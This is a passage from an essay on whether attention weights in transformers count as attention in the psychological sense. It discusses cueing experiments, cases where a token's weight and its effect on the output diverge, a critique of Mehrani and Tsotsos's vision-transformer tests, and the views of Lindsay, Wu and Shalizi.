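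An experimenter could also give a language model a real cue in words. The prompt might contain two passages and begin with "The answer is in the first passage", "The answer is in the second passage" or the neutral "The answer is in one of the passages". Comparing the probability of the right answer across the three versions would show how much a valid cue helps and how much a misleading one hurts, without examining the weights. Response time is of little use here, because a standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers. To test whether the weights were responsible for the benefit, the experimenter could rerun the prompt with the valid cue but force the attention heads to use the weights they had computed for the neutral version. If the benefit disappeared, the change in weights would have been necessary for it. If the benefit survived, the cue must have worked in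 some other way, perhaps by changing what the value vectors contained.

### When weight and effect come apart

A cueing effect cannot be large without making a difference to behaviour, since the difference is what it measures. An attention weight can. Consider a head with four tokens to read, whose output is a single number that the model adds to the score of its answer:

| Token | Weight | Value | Change in the score if the value is set to 0 | Where something similar happens |
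|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact needed | 0.60 | 1 | −0.60 | Retrieval heads copying a needle |
| Start marker | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | Do-nothing attention sinks |
| "not" | 0.08 | −5 | +0.40 | The models in which Pruthi and colleagues found reliance on tokens with almost no weight |
| Comma | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.01 | Most tokens in the long contexts that Joshi and colleagues cut down |

The weight matches the effect for the fact, where both are high, and for the comma, where both are low. A heat map would be misleading about the other two, because it would make the start marker look about four times as important as "not", although the marker adds nothing and "not" cancels two-thirds of what the fact contributes.

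The same token can also move from one group to another when the experiment changes. Deleting the start marker and redistributing its weight to the other tokens raises the score from 0.21 to 0.30. The marker has an effect in this experiment because it had been limiting the head's output. So it makes little sense to say that a token has a high weight and a low effect without saying what was done to it.

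In the example, "not" also shows why a large effect isn't the same as priority. The head took in very little of "not", but that little had a large effect on the answer. The word had low priority in this head if priority means the share of processing a token receives, but high priority if it means influence over what the model does next. Psychologists using the cueing task don't have to choose between these definitions, because the volunteers' only job is to respond to the target.

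### Can vision transformers find the odd one out?

In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) compared transformers with what psychologists know about human vision. They tested 11 trained models of five designs.

Mehrani and Tsotsos argue from the attention formula, interpreting the dot product of a query and a key as the similarity between two image patches. Each patch takes in more from the patches it resembles, and so becomes more like them. They equate this with grouping by similarity, people's tendency to see a row of red shapes among blue ones as belonging together. They add that human attention depends partly on goals, which reach the visual system through feedback. Signals in a vision transformer run only forwards, so at best it could have the kind of attention that a conspicuous object attracts.

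To test for grouping, they made 1,800 images, each with four rows of small figures. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. For each channel (one entry of the attention module's output vectors), they averaged the output over each group and computed

$$\text{grouping index} = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two averages. The index is 0 if the module treats both groups alike. In one standard model, ViT-base, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The other models also scored above 0 in nearly all layers.

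This is weak evidence of grouping. Averages of 0.6 and 0.4 are enough for an index of 0.2, and because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, even random differences push the index above 0. A channel that simply responds to red would score highly on red and blue figures even if no patch had received information from another. A better comparison would have been with the same channels before the attention module, or with an untrained model.

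The other test was to find the odd one out. People find a single red item among green ones almost at once. The researchers used 2,514 artificial images, each with a 7-by-7 grid of figures in which one differed in colour, size or orientation, and 2,001 photographs of similar objects with one exception. They averaged the attention module's output over all its channels to make a map of each image. For the artificial images, they then found the highest point on the map, masked it, moved to the next highest, and counted the steps it took to reach the odd item.

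For ViT-base, chance was about 6% of targets found within 15 steps and 40% within 100. Most of its layers did worse, and in most of the models the attention maps did no better than chance. Maps made from the hidden states after the residual connection were generally above chance, especially for colour. In the photographs, the odd object had a lower peak than the others, when it should have had a higher one, in every layer of every model except some later layers of two BEiT models. In the best of the older convolutional networks, which have no attention layers, the odd object's peak was 1.4 times as high as the others.

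Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that these modules group by similarity and do not perform attention. The modules do differ from human vision in failing to highlight odd items. But this failure is weaker evidence about attention weights than their title suggests, because they did not measure the weights. The output at a patch shows what that patch received. If every other patch had put most of its weight on the odd item, the odd item's own output might still not have stood out.

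The models also weren't trained to pick out odd items. Most had learned to name the main object in a photograph, which doesn't require finding the one green apple among red ones. Versions of BEiT with the same architecture but different training produced very different maps, which makes it hard to draw a conclusion about what self-attention does in general.

Later work supports the grouping account for some layers but not others. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) analysed the matrix that combines a head's query and key matrices. It found that in many models, especially those trained to classify images, early layers attend more to similar patches and late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones. Some late heads link an object to its background or to another relevant object, which gives a patch context instead of making it more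 like similar patches.

The formula allows this because queries and keys come from different matrices. Suppose two patches have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the combined matrix swaps the two entries of any vector it multiplies. The first patch scores 0 with itself and 1 with the second, so before any scaling it puts a weight of 0.27 on itself and 0.73 on the second, dissimilar patch. Language models do something similar when an induction head at "Aunt" attends to "Sally". Grouping by similarity is therefore one thing attention heads can learn, and Mehrani and Tsotsos were wrong to infer it from the dot product.

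### What would make a weight a form of attention?

Lindsay defines attention by its function, as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". By this standard, she finds that self-attention resembles biological attention less than earlier translation networks did. In those networks, what the decoder was about to write determined which source words it drew on, so the needs of the task controlled the weights. In self-attention, words adjust to one another without an obvious controller. She suggests that the closest parallel in psychology is priming, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital".

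The comparison with priming suits a model like BERT, which reads a whole text at once, but it is less apt for a model that generates text. Such a model's query at the last position can depend on the prompt's instructions and on what the model has written so far, and the weights can change at every step as the task requires. Zhao and colleagues hold that weights are "entirely data-driven" and lack the goal-directed control found in people, but a language model's data usually includes the goal, since the user has typed it in.

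The other half of Lindsay's definition, the limited resource, applies less easily to ordinary softmax attention, which computes a weight for every token it is allowed to read. Sparse attention fits better because it saves computation by reading only part of the context. But if any part of a sparse attention model controls a limited resource, it is the component that selects what the head can read, not the attention weights.

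The philosopher Wayne Wu holds that a subject attends to something if and only if the subject selects it for further processing in order to respond to it. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, he defends the weaker half of this view, that selecting something to guide a response is enough for attending to it. He argues that psychologists already rely on this weaker claim whenever they design an experiment. In the cueing task, people can respond correctly only if they select the target, so correct responses show that they attended to it.

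A large attention weight doesn't meet Wu's condition by itself. The weight would have to pick out one token among several, and the model's response would have to depend on that choice. A retrieval head that copies a needle plausibly does both, but a do-nothing sink doesn't guide the response to anything in particular. The condition also requires a subject that does the selecting. An attention head is hardly a subject, and the condition leaves open whether a whole language model could be one.

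Wu's approach also makes the weights less central than they first appear. Researchers attribute attention to bees because bees can respond selectively to a place, even though they lack a neocortex, the brain region examined in most research on primate attention. If the same reasoning applies to a language model, its selective responses would be the evidence of attention, and the weights would be one possible means of producing them. The same standard counts against the odd-one-out test, because nothing the vision transformers had been trained to do required them to select the odd item.

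Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, thinks the name is simply misleading. He points out that the operation is a form of kernel smoothing, which statisticians have used since the 1960s to estimate an unknown value from known ones nearby:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_j K(x, x_j)\, y_j}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

Here *K* is larger for points that are more relevant to *x*. For example, one could estimate the temperature in a village by averaging the readings from two weather stations, with a weight of 0.75 for the nearer station and 0.25 for the other. If the nearer station reports 20 degrees and the other reports 10, the estimate is 17.5. We would not normally say that the estimate was attending to the nearer station, even though that station has the larger weight. The formula for an attention head has the same form, with a query in place of *x*, keys in place of the *x_j*, value vectors in place of the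 *y_j*, and the exponential of the scaled dot product in place of *K*.

Shalizi is right about the arithmetic, and his description is a good guard against reading too much into the word "attention". But a model built from thousands of such averages may still give priority to some of its input, just as people have attention even though their neurons can be described as adding up inputs. The transformer's version of smoothing also has a learned *K*, which can put nearly all the weight on one distant token and switch to another at the next word. The average is then close to a selection, though only an experiment on the output can show whether the model uses that selection.
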